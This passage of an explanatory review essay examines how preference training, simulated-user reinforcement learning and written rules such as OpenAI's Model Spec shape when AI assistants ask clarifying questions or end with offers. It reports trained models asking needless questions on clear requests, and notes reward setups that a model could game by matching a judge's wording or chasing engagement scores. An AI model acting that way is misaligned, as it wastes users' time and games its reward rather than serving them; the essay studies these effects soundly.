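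A separate model trained to detect ambiguity did better on that last measure, at 59.0%, but using its decisions led to slightly worse final answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that their method also avoids asking about ambiguous requests when the model could not use the reply, which is the right behaviour if the aim is a better result.

One result suggests that the simulation overstated the value of asking. On requests with a single accepted answer, the Llama 2 model trained always to ask scored 38.3, while the one that answered directly scored 25.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help models find correct answers even when a request is clear. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 gave hints when it replied as the user, because it had the expected answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer itself, but others could still have included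 hints. Real users who ask a factual question usually can't give such hints, because they don't know the answer.

### What human raters chose

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about human raters. The researchers searched seven preference datasets for patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted the two replies in each pair into numerical representations of their meaning and subtracted one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder broke each difference down into a few recurring features, which a language model described in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

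One of the seven datasets was HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues' work at Anthropic. In that dataset, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised a reply's win rate by 7 percentage points, and this feature appeared in 24% of the data. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered the win rate by 14 points.

A seven-point gap corresponds to win rates of roughly 46.5% and 53.5%, a much narrower margin than in the football example, and to a score difference of about 0.14. By the same idealised arithmetic, with β at 0.1, an assistant would go from asking half the time to asking about 20% of the time. A fairly weak preference in the labels could therefore have a large effect on behaviour.

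Movva and colleagues point out that the finding is a correlation, and the direct replies may have been better in other ways that the analysis did not capture. The raters may also have been right to prefer direct advice if many of the questions in HH-RLHF were needless. Movva and colleagues worry that a model trained on such choices may learn to avoid all uncertainty instead of learning to answer where an answer is possible.

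*Dataset Featurization* (2025) offers weaker evidence from the same dataset. Among the 50 features in its preference model, "implies a misunderstanding" was one of the most influential, and it counted against a reply. A clarifying question might give that impression, but so might a reply that got the request wrong.

### What preference training does to questions

Raters' choices matter only if training changes how the assistant behaves. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, tested whether it does, using conversations between people in emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had a model write the next message from the conversation so far. GPT-4 then sorted the human and model messages by type.

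In this scheme, a clarification checks the meaning of something already said. A follow-up asks for more about it, and a closing offer does not count as one. In one conversation, a person is leaving for a new position and is sad that friends at work are upset about it. The human supporter asks, "Are you happy about the new position?", while GPT-3.5 offers sympathy and advice.

In the emotional-support conversations, human supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages and a clarifying question in 3.1%. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 10.8% and 0%. To find out which stage of training was responsible for the difference, Shaikh and colleagues tested open models. They trained Mistral 7B first on example conversations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset. They also tested existing versions of Llama 7B trained on human preference data, including HH-RLHF,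 some with DPO and others with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

The agreement column below uses kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) to compare where the model and the human supporter asked for clarification.

| Model | Follow-ups | Clarifications | Agreement on clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, example conversations only | 20.0% | 0.5% | 0.12 |
| Mistral, then DPO | 16.0% | 0.9% | 0.10 |
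| Llama, example conversations only | 15.2% | 2.2% | 0.14 |
| Llama, then DPO | 11.2% | 2.1% | 0.05 |
| Llama, then PPO | 12.1% | 2.6% | 0.07 |

Preference training reduced follow-ups in every comparison, by between a fifth and just over a quarter. Clarifications hardly changed, and became slightly more common in two of the three comparisons. The general decline in such conversational acts that Shaikh and colleagues report is an average over several kinds and doesn't hold for clarifications alone. Clarifications also had little room to decline, since Mistral asked for clarification in only one message out of 200 before preference training.

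In the Mistral experiment, Shaikh and colleagues saved ten versions of the model during DPO and found that agreement on when to ask for clarification fell as training went on, with a correlation of −0.78. Each kappa is very uncertain because clarifications are so rare in these conversations, but the result suggests that preference training made the questions less well timed without making them rarer.

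Telling a model to ask more questions didn't solve the timing problem either, and seems to have made it ask reflexively. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to use clarifications and follow-ups, but not too many, its follow-up rate rose to 42.3%, well above the human rate. Its clarification rate rose to 1.2%, but where it asked for clarification matched where human supporters did no better than chance.

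The models in these experiments are old and mostly small. *Let Me Clarify* (October 2026) still describes clarifying behaviour as rare in practice, but only as background, and it does not repeat the training experiment. Movva and colleagues' newer evidence is about the labels, so it supports the first half of the mechanism. It does not show how strongly preference training affects clarifying questions in current assistants.

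### Whether models can predict the user's reply

A clarifying question is useful only because of the reply it gets, so we might expect an assistant that asks good questions to have some idea of what the user would say. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle tested this in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (April 2026). They gave each of 11 open-weight models a request and the model's own response, then had it write the user's next message. Another language model judged whether that message was a genuine reaction to something in the conversation.

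On school maths problems, five of the eight Qwen3.5 models never produced a genuine user reaction when set to always choose the most probable next token. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of the problems but reacted as a user in only 0.8% of cases. The Qwen models mostly repeated the original request, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models tended to repeat the assistant's response. Genuine reactions were more common on some other tasks, with gpt-oss-20b reaching 20.7% on a set of difficult science questions.

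When the researchers sampled tokens more randomly, Qwen3.5-27B went from 0% to 22% on the maths problems. The model could therefore produce plausible user reactions, but they were seldom its most likely continuations.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried adding a generic question, such as "What do you think?", to the end of the assistant's response. In one example, the assistant had written a poem about eucalyptus trees, and GLM-4.7, an open-weight model playing the user, replied to the added question, "The poem is great, but I requested at least 350 words." On one set of instruction-following tasks, such questions raised gpt-oss-120b's rate of genuine reactions from 1.3% to 25.7%. They barely changed GLM-4.7's rate, and the largest Qwen model's rate fell from 7.7% to 4.7%.

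These low rates are not as bad as they look. A user who has just received a correct answer to a maths problem may have nothing to add, and may well move on to the next problem, which the judge would count as a failure. An assistant could also learn that asking "soccer or American football?" leads to better outcomes even if it can't write a convincing user message. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training on single-turn data may be one cause of the low rates, but they did not isolate the effect of preference labels.

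They did show that training can change the result. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, scoring its replies partly by how the conversation continued. Its rate of genuine reactions on the instruction-following tasks rose from 1% to 10%, and its maths accuracy improved slightly. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised the rate to 48%, but maths accuracy fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. Neither method trained the model to write user messages.

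### Why closing offers may escape the penalty

Unlike a clarifying question, which takes the place of an answer, a closing offer such as "Would you like me to add a packing list?" comes after an answer the rater can already use. Ignoring it takes a second or two. The same labels might therefore discourage questions before an answer but tolerate, or even encourage, offers after it. None of the studies above tests this conjecture.

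A slight preference for offers would be enough to make them common. In a hypothetical case, raters compare two copies of the same trip plan, one of which ends with an offer. If 52 out of 100 pick the version with the offer, the difference in scores is only 0.08. With β at 0.1, an assistant that initially included an offer in half its plans would then include one in about 69% of them. If only 48 picked that version, the rate would fall to about 31%. When raters barely care, small chance differences in the labels can therefore determine what the assistant learns.

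Some indirect evidence supports a preference for offers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language models used as judges preferred the more verbose response 60.1% of the time, and an offer makes a response longer. A rater who sees an offer once also has little reason to object to it, while someone who uses an assistant all day may see the same kind of offer dozens of times.

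Shaikh and colleagues' analysis of UltraFeedback suggests the opposite. Questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred responses and 18.4% of rejected ones. But they counted any question anywhere in the response, so an offer of a packing list counted the same as a question about the children's ages. Such offers could have been popular even if questions overall were not. A simple first check would be to separate responses that are mainly a question from those that give a full answer and then end with one.

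A dataset may also contain no information about whether raters like offers. Movva and colleagues point out that raters can express a preference only about features that differ between the two replies. If both replies come from a model that ends nearly everything with an offer, the rater's choice doesn't show whether the offer was welcome. The habit could then survive preference training because raters never compared a reply that had an offer with one that didn't.

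A proper test would add a closing offer to one of two otherwise identical answers and have both raters and reward models compare them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used a similar approach to reduce other biases, adding training pairs in which the altered response was rejected. The comparison should also cover whole conversations, because a rater who sees a single offer can't judge what it is like to get one after every answer.

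## Training a model to ask with simulated users

Zhang and colleagues used simulated replies to label clarifying questions. Other researchers have the assistant talk with a simulated user during training. The simulated user leaves out something, such as a preference or a necessary fact, and the assistant can ask about it. The training program scores the final answer and makes the assistant more likely to ask the kinds of questions that led to good answers.

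A good final answer depends on three skills: deciding whether to ask, choosing what to ask, and using the reply. An assistant planning the family trip fails at the first if it asks for the children's ages when the parent has just given them. It fails at the second if it asks about the family's favourite colours, and at the third if it learns from a reply that one child is two but still plans a six-hour hike. A single score for the final answer does not separate these skills.

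An early method, described in *Assistance with large language models* (2022), fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate examples of answering clear questions directly, asking about vague ones, and using the clarification to respond. The fine-tuned model was more accurate than a baseline that could not ask. Later methods let the model find good questions by trial and error instead of giving it examples.

### One training loop from start to finish

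In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B to ask questions about the person it was helping before it answered. They call these clarifying questions, but many elicit preferences, for instance when the request is "Can you recommend me a good book to read".

The researchers took 550 everyday requests from a public dataset and had GPT-4 write 110 personas, or short character sketches. One persona, June, owns a small bistro in Brooklyn, likes indie music and has a cat called Monet. Two training sets each paired every one of 250 requests with every one of 50 personas, and a test set did the same with 50 requests and 10 personas, for a total of 25,500 combinations. GPT-4 then read each request together with its persona and wrote a "gold" response tailored to that person.

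One round of training works like this:

1. Mistral sees the request but not the persona. It asks a question, and a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, replies in character. This goes on for one to three exchanges.
2. The program runs ten such conversations for every pair of request and persona.
3. It scores each conversation by how probable the gold response becomes for the original, untrained Mistral, and keeps the best of the ten.
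4. The current version of Mistral writes a final response to the conversation that was kept.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original Mistral on those questions and final responses. They exclude the simulated user's replies from the loss, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the user.

The new model then starts the next round, with requests and personas from the other training set. Andukuri and colleagues ran three rounds.

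The score in step 3 is

$$\text{score}(s) = \log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

where t is the request, s the conversation, g the gold response and p_base the original model's probability. In a constructed case, the user wants a pasta recipe and is vegetarian, so the gold response is a recipe with lentils. After a conversation about diet, its log probability might be −200. After a conversation about the size of the user's kitchen, it might be −230, and the program would keep the first. Because the original model does the scoring throughout, the model in training can't raise its score by learning to write gold responses. It has to bring out information that makes them more predictable.

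Step 4 is meant to keep the model from forgetting how to answer, since a model fine-tuned only on questions may learn to reply to everything with another question. In principle, Andukuri and colleagues add a penalty for moving the distribution of final responses away from that of the previous round, but in practice they get this effect by including the previous model's own response in the training conversation.

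GPT-4 judged the results by choosing which of two final responses better suited the request and the persona. After two rounds, the trained model beat the original in 72% of comparisons. When the researchers left the final responses out of training, the win rate fell with each round, as they had expected. When they trained on the gold responses instead, the win rate dropped at first and then settled at 50%, which is chance. GPT-4 had seen the whole persona when it wrote those responses, so the model learned to mention personal details that the user had never revealed.

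### Better questions or better use of the replies

Andukuri and colleagues also gave the trained model's conversations to the original Mistral and had it write the final responses. These beat the original model's usual responses only 57% of the time after two rounds of training, and 50% after three. Better questions therefore helped little unless the model had also learned to use the replies. The 72% mostly reflects the two skills together, so it does not measure how much the questions alone improved.

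In another check, the simulated user answered as the wrong persona. The gold responses still became more probable during training, though they stayed much less probable than with the right persona. Andukuri and colleagues attribute this increase to overlap between personas. For example, Reece, a semi-retired criminal profiler, enjoys music and cooking, as June does, so her answers also reveal something about him. Some of the improvement in the score therefore came from information that would fit many users.

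The gold responses are a questionable target. One simulated user, Zara, is an astrophysicist who receives anonymous letters. When she asks how to prepare for a job interview, GPT-4's gold response tells her to expect surprising questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A real applicant might find this odd, but the model is still rewarded for questions that bring out such details. GPT-4 also judged the final comparison, and no people took part, so the win rate depends on what GPT-4 rates as a personal answer.

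STaR-GATE teaches a model what to ask and how to use the reply, but not whether to ask. The program sets the number of exchanges at random, and the model starts with a question even when the user requests the basics of quantum computing.

### Removing a fact

The same loop can be used with a hidden fact instead of a hidden preference. *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples* (Toles, Huang and Yu, 2025) starts with trivia questions that require combining several facts, and deletes one of those facts from the context. Its example question is when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. The context names the composer as Terry Riley, but the sentence with his date of birth has been deleted.

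Llama 3 8B had to ask questions to recover a deleted sentence. A second model played a knowledgeable expert and replied by picking one sentence from a list of about 40. The researchers made up to 40 attempts per example, kept only the questions that brought back the deleted sentence, and fine-tuned Llama on those.

Deleting the fact lowered the score, and Toles and colleagues measured how much of that loss the reply recovered. Llama's questions recovered 26.9% of the loss before training and 37.2% after, compared with 41.7% for GPT-4o. A dummy program that only repeated the trivia question recovered 22.5%. They suspect that the answering model favoured sentences that shared words with the question, so a model in this setup could score higher by matching its wording to the answering model's tendencies.

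This reward is more clear-cut than STaR-GATE's because there is a known missing fact and a correct answer. But it covers only what to ask. The researchers say they assume that asking has no downside and leave out how to recognise when something is missing. Their setup also suits asking a database or an expert better than asking a typical user, since somebody who wants to know Riley's date of birth can't supply it.

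### Learning from the conversations that failed

STaR-GATE discards nine of every ten conversations, so the model never learns directly from a wasted question. Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, keep both the best and the worst. They first fine-tune on good conversations, as STaR-GATE does, and then use DPO to make the best conversation's questions more likely relative to the worst one's. They apply a second DPO loss to the final responses and combine the two:

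$$L = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,L_{\text{questions}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,L_{\text{responses}}$$

Setting λ to 2 gives final responses two thirds of the weight. This was the best of the four values compared, though the differences were small.

GPT-4 judged TO-GATE's responses better than the untrained model's in 83.2% of comparisons, against 73.8% for STaR-GATE. DPO without the initial fine-tuning won only 61.3%, which Dou and Liu attribute to noise in the automatically generated conversations. They averaged these win rates over both orders of presentation because GPT-4's judgments depended heavily on which response came first. STaR-GATE won 82% of comparisons in one order and 66% in the other, a 16-point gap, larger than TO-GATE's 9.4-point lead over it.

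Late in training, TO-GATE's questions kept improving, as measured by how probable the gold responses were after its conversations, but the win rate of its own responses no longer rose consistently. Removing the part of the method that trains the questions lowered the win rate by 5.65 percentage points, and removing the separate treatment of final responses lowered it by 2.12.

Both methods use the score only to select conversations. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, use it to weight them instead. In its simplest form the objective is

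$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{s} r(s)\,\log \pi(s)$$

where r(s) is the reward for a simulated conversation s and π(s) is the probability that the model produces its side of it. Suppose three conversations earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. STaR-GATE would train on the first alone, and TO-GATE would contrast the first with the third. Reward weighting trains on all three, with almost as much weight on the second as on the first and very little on the third.

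Mukherjee and colleagues argue that methods based on fine-tuning and DPO have extra settings to tune and do not optimise the reward directly. They report that their own method improves on those methods in both reward and language quality. It is offline, meaning that it learns from conversations simulated beforehand. This makes it practical but limits it to the kinds of question those conversations contain. If rewards are never negative, the model also still imitates bad conversations a little.

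### Rewarding questions against a checklist

A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which question helped, so *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) scores each question the assistant asks. To make an example, a language model removes facts from an exam question or makes them vague, then records them in a checklist. A case about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "A patient presents with chest pain", and the checklist contains his age, his medical history, the sudden onset and details of the heart trace. A second kind of example keeps all the facts but adds a confident false claim, which the assistant has to correct.

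A larger model, Qwen3-30B, reads each message, decides whether it is a question or an answer, marks which checklist items it asks about, and replies as the user. It also supplies the rewards:

| When | What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last turn | Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Before the last turn | Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Before the last turn | Asks about some of the items | 0.8 |
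| Before the last turn | Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Last turn | Gives a correct answer | 1.0 |
| Last turn | Gives a wrong answer | −1.0 |
| Last turn | Is still asking | −2.0 |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on these rewards with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt. On AskBench, their test of incomplete exam questions, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of answers the model gave only after obtaining every missing fact rose from 21.4% to 67.9%.

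Some of that accuracy came from the model getting better at exam questions in general. Training raised its average accuracy on the complete versions of the four exams from 55.7% to 74.3%, and on the complete medical exam from 65.3% to 93.6%. But its accuracy on incomplete questions also rose from about 60% of its accuracy on complete ones to about 83%, so the model very probably got better at asking or at using the replies too.

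Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of the incomplete questions correctly, although it had obtained every missing fact in only 12.4% of the cases it answered. Either it guessed well or many of the deleted facts were unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues built their training examples by the same procedure, so the rewards may sometimes have trained the model to ask for information it didn't need.

The size of the rewards could also encourage the model to spread its questions over more turns than the user needs. If training adds up rewards across turns, the model receives 1.6 for asking for the missing facts over two turns and 1.0 for asking for them all at once.

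### Scoring a reply by what follows it

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do not reward questions as such. They give each reply a future-turn reward, an average over several simulated continuations of the conversation:

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{engagement}\,\right]$$

Here m is the reply. Success measures the final result, such as whether the code passes its tests. The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model rates how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1. To limit computation, the researchers simulate only a few turns ahead, and they found two turns a good compromise.

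In one of their cases, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. The trained model asks about such choices first. A language model judging the immediate replies for helpfulness rates the code higher. Scoring by task success alone gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no solution yet. The future-turn reward is much higher for the question, because the simulated conversation after it ends in correct code.

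Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. In one version, accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, while the model's output fell from about 3,400 tokens per conversation to 2,370. Success on programming tasks rose from 9.3% to 13.0%. These gains are modest and start from a low base.

They then recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with an assistant they could not identify. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and participants spent 10.4% less time. They spent 15.6% less time with the trained model than with a version instructed to be proactive. One participant complained that the instructed version "asked me the same questions over and over". Another participant had to repeat information already given to the trained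 model.

The study is stronger evidence than any simulated score that good questions can save time during a long piece of work. But participants were paid $10 per conversation and had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show how many people would have given up when the assistant asked a question instead of starting to write.

### When the user doesn't know yet

All of these simulated users already know what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who discovers their preferences during the conversation. In the paper's example, a user wants a personal essay with "a unique tone" but can't say more. They would eventually choose a tone that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained. They can't answer if the assistant asks what type of tone they want, but a draft that is far too emotional helps them begin to see what they want.

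The program represents the user's wishes as trees that run from vague to specific. Claude Sonnet 4.5 builds the trees from existing stories, articles and drawings by listing what each work contains and making the list more abstract step by step. The simulated user starts with a few vague wishes and can express only those it has discovered. It discovers a more specific wish when the assistant asks about it directly or shows something that satisfies it. Enough near misses also lead it to discover the wish.

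The reward for each reply is the number of new wishes it uncovers, minus a penalty for length above a threshold. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a reply that uncovers at least one new wish can't score below zero.

Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen scored 45.2 for wishes discovered, compared with 35.2 for the original model and 39.0 for the original model with instructions to help users explore. It also wrote about a third less than the instructed model. The finished pieces improved less, satisfying 33.7% of the most specific wishes compared with 30.8% for the instructed model, so the trained model did not use everything it uncovered to improve the text.

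CollabLLM discovered slightly fewer wishes than the untrained Llama on all three kinds of task. Kim and colleagues explain that CollabLLM mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer. They had designed these users so that broad questions would fail, which gives their method, DiscoverLLM, an advantage in this comparison. They also report that DiscoverLLM matched or exceeded the baselines when tested with CollabLLM's simulated user.

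Seventy-five people then tried the original Qwen, the instructed version or the trained one on a writing task. Of those who used the original, 80% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 72% for the instructed version and 84% for the trained one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between the trained model and the original is one person. The timing results were somewhat better for the trained model. Its users finished at least as quickly as the others, and their times varied less. Several praised its suggestions, while some found the options overwhelming.

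The trees are fixed before the conversation begins, so the assistant can only reveal wishes the simulated user already has. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form preferences during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over them. A model trained this way could steer people towards whatever options it tends to offer, and the reward would not reflect this. The simulated user also never changes its mind, which looks reasonable for short writing tasks, as the researchers found a genuine reversal in only 4 of the 75 real conversations.

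### What training does to clear requests

Training a model to ask for missing information can also make it ask questions when a request is already clear. A sound test for this needs clear requests, and most of these methods train without any labeled as clear.

| Method | Clear requests in training | Charge for asking | Questions on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE and TO-GATE | None set apart; every conversation begins with a question | None, for up to three exchanges | No rate in the main results |
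| Fact removal (Toles and colleagues) | None | None | Not studied |
| CollabLLM | None set apart | Tokens, to a maximum of 1 | Up from 9.6% to 27.7% |
| AskBench rewards | None; every request lacks a fact or contains a false claim | 0.8 if the question targets nothing on the checklist | Up from 0% to 37.5% or 50% |
| DiscoverLLM | None; the user always starts with vague wishes | Tokens above a threshold, to a maximum of 1 | No rate in the main results |

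Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on questions about short passages, a task it had not trained on. Training raised the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification from 16.3% to 52.8%. It added 36.6 useful questions per 100 ambiguous requests and 18.1 needless ones per 100 clear requests, so the model did not simply learn to ask reflexively. If fewer than about a third of a user's requests are ambiguous, the added needless questions outnumber the added useful ones. The user may still benefit overall if wrong answers would be harmful enough.

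For AskBench, Zhao and colleagues used IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions for agents. Qwen answered every clear instruction directly before training, but only 62.5% of them afterwards. A version trained to correct false claims answered 50% directly. These percentages are consistent with a test of only eight clear instructions, in which case the drops would be three and four instructions. The direction of the change is worrying, but its size is very uncertain. Zhao and colleagues describe the change as a bias towards caution that developers can adjust according to how burdensome interaction is.

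The version trained on false claims also often kept asking questions after everything on the checklist was settled. It asked at least one such unnecessary question in 46.3% of conversations on that part of AskBench, compared with 0.8% for the original Qwen.

Penalising length does little to prevent this. A question is much shorter than a draft, so a length penalty can favour asking over answering. Once a conversation reaches CollabLLM's maximum length penalty, further questions add nothing to it. DiscoverLLM doesn't penalise short questions.

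Rewarding engagement may lead models to ask even more unnecessary questions. Kim and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained only by fine-tuning on their best conversations often offered options or asked questions several turns in a row. In creative writing, a judge gave it the highest interactivity score of any Qwen version, 90.4 out of 100, although it discovered no more of the users' wishes than the untrained model. DPO and reinforcement learning then taught the model to alternate between exploring and doing the work. CollabLLM's reward includes a similar engagement rating, which may be one reason it asks extra questions on clear requests, though this is conjecture.

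A more direct remedy is to train on both ambiguous and clear requests. The method described earlier that simulates next turns did this, and favored the direct answer when asking and answering tied. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. Training adds a bonus, a penalty or nothing at the end of a conversation, depending on whether the request is labeled ambiguous and whether the model asked a question. Each question also earns separate credit for the information it recovers. The model gets no bonus just for not asking about a clear request, so it can't do well by asking nothing and answering badly. This approach depends on reliable labels, and people often disagree about which requests are ambiguous.

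### How far simulated users resemble people

Simulated users reply every time, stay polite and seldom contradict themselves. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of how assistants handle customer-service requests. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave more positive feedback than people did, which matters when a training method uses such ratings as a reward.

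In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks from the same test with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that simulated the user shifted an assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Success rates with simulated users were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on the hardest. Simulated users were the least accurate substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a model trained on them may learn to question some groups of users better than others.

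*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, and concludes that simulated users can effectively and cheaply replace people in testing assistants. The findings are compatible, because a simulated user may rank two assistants correctly while overstating how well both would do with real customers.

A simulated user needs to be better for training than for testing, because the model adjusts to whatever earns a reward. Andukuri and colleagues saw some sign of this when they changed the model playing the user in STaR-GATE. The best win rate fell from 72% with Mixtral to 65% with Mistral 7B and 62% with Gemma 7B. The weaker models may just have been worse at playing a persona, but Andukuri and colleagues recommend training with several simulated users. DiscoverLLM was more robust, keeping its lead over the baselines when Kim and colleagues changed the model playing the user or the rules for discovering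 wishes.

None of these variations lets the simulated user leave, though a question can make a real user do so. In the earlier arithmetic, a right trip plan was worth 10 and a guess that was right six times in ten was worth 6.8. If three questions are enough to get the plan right, asking them is worth 10 with a simulated user who always replies. If one real user in ten leaves at each question and gets nothing, 73% receive the plan and the average value is 7.3. If 15% leave each time, the average falls to 6.1, which is worse than guessing. Developers could simulate users leaving, but they would need a realistic rate, and the user studies of CollabLLM and DiscoverLLM can't provide one because both required at least eight turns.

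## How written rules and system prompts tell an assistant to ask

Developers also write rules for when an assistant should ask. A rule affects the assistant only if someone applies it, either during training or when the model is in use. A hypothetical rule might read, "If the user wants a travel plan and has not said where they are starting from, ask." This rule could come to affect the assistant's behaviour in three ways.

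People who write example conversations for fine-tuning can follow the rule and include replies that ask for the starting point. Raters can also follow it when they choose between replies, as can a model grader, which is a language model that scores replies against written instructions. Training on these examples or ratings changes the model itself, so the habit remains even when the rule isn't in the prompt. The developer can instead put the rule in the system prompt, which the model reads at the start of every conversation. This works immediately, without retraining, but stops working when the developer deletes the rule.

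OpenAI published the first *Model Spec* in May 2024, intending it as guidelines for the researchers and data labelers who create data for RLHF. OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, though parts came from documentation it had already used for the same purpose. By the time of *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it was training models towards the document and evaluating them against it. That publication mentions deliberative alignment, a technique in which a model learns written policies and reasons about them before it replies. It also says that different kinds of behaviour often need different techniques, so we can't tell from it which technique taught a particular model to ask questions.

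For a survey study, OpenAI also prompted a model to rank replies according to the *Model Spec*, and people agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80% of the time. The study doesn't show that OpenAI uses this grader in training. OpenAI cautions that it had earlier trained the grader on human preference data, which probably affects how the grader interprets the rules. If those preferences came from raters who saw one turn at a time, the grader might rate a clarifying question as inappropriate when the rule's writers would have welcomed it, though this is conjecture.

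The use of system prompts is easier to confirm. OpenAI's release notes for January 22, 2026 describe a "Personality System Prompt Update" meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. This shows that OpenAI adjusts conversational manner through the system prompt, though the note covers tone and does not mention questions.

*SpecEval* (2025) reports that Anthropic trains Claude against a written set of behavioural principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In Anthropic's original 2022 method, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies using the principles, to produce examples for fine-tuning. A model then uses the principles to choose between pairs of replies, to produce preference labels.

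| Route | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | Stated in 2024 as the intended use of the *Model Spec* | Confirmed: a model rewrites replies by the constitution |
| Scoring of replies | Intended for human labelers in 2024; the model grader is confirmed only for a survey study | Confirmed: a model compares replies by the constitution |
| System prompt | Confirmed for conversational manner in January 2026 | Confirmed: Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps |

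Supposedly leaked system prompts online are unconfirmed unless the developer vouches for them. A model coaxed into repeating its instructions may omit or invent parts, and the developer may have changed the prompt since. Users have little way to check because the real prompt is usually hidden. If an assistant ends every reply by offering more help, they therefore can't tell whether the habit comes from training or from the prompt.

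### From a switch to a judgement

In the May 2024 version, OpenAI planned a setting called "interactive", on by default, that would have the assistant use a chatty style and ask clarifying questions. With the setting off, the assistant would return exactly what the request called for, in the exact format, and would go ahead even if the request was somewhat ambiguous. The application controlled the setting, so the model didn't have to work out whether a person was there to answer.

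In a hypothetical case, a travel company's software sends "Plan a three-day family trip" to the model and copies the reply into the family's calendar. If the model replies "Where are you starting from?", the family finds that question in its calendar. Turning off the setting that lets the model ask questions prevents this, but the model then has to invent a starting city.

When the setting was on, the assistant was to ask a clarifying question if the task was "markedly unclear". OpenAI also encouraged check-backs and closing offers, without any further condition. An assistant that ended every chat reply with "Would you like more detail?" would have been doing what OpenAI encouraged, even if the reply was already complete.

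The rule changed in the February 2025 version. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, lists the new rule as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The new rule makes stating an assumption an equal alternative to asking a question, which fits the earlier arithmetic.

In the overview of the February version, OpenAI (2025) says the assistant should ask to avoid mistakes such as deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". This comes close to the condition that an answer must be able to change what the assistant does. If the assistant has misunderstood the user, sorting the files into folders is a nuisance, but deleting them may destroy years of photographs.

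By October, OpenAI (2025) no longer listed "interactive" among the settings. The model has to judge from context whether to ask, and that context can be limited. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant reached through its programming interface can't know whether there is an end user separate from the developer. The assistant can cope by stating an assumption where it does no harm, as with the code comment in the JavaScript example.

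The rule about asking is a guideline, the lowest of the document's five levels of authority, which are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Only explicit instructions can override user-level instructions, but a guideline can also be overridden by hints, such as context or what the assistant knows of the user's history. Suppose a developer's instructions are "Return only an itinerary, in the format below". They imply that the assistant shouldn't ask questions, which is enough to override the guideline. If the user then types "Ask me before you assume anything", the developer's instruction still takes priority because it has higher authority.

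This low rank makes it easy to adjust how often the assistant asks. A user who keeps replying "just pick one" should get fewer questions without finding a setting or writing a formal instruction. But the model may misread a hint. Someone who writes short, hurried messages may want fewer questions, or may just type that way and still be annoyed by a travel plan that starts from the wrong city.

In September 2025, OpenAI separately added rules about how far an agent may act without further agreement. It also added a section called "No other objectives", which OpenAI says commits it to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. A teaser fits poorly with that commitment. An ordinary closing offer is harder to judge, because some users do want the packing list, and nobody can tell from a single reply whether the developer hoped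 to help the user or to prolong the visit.

### The version of October 2026

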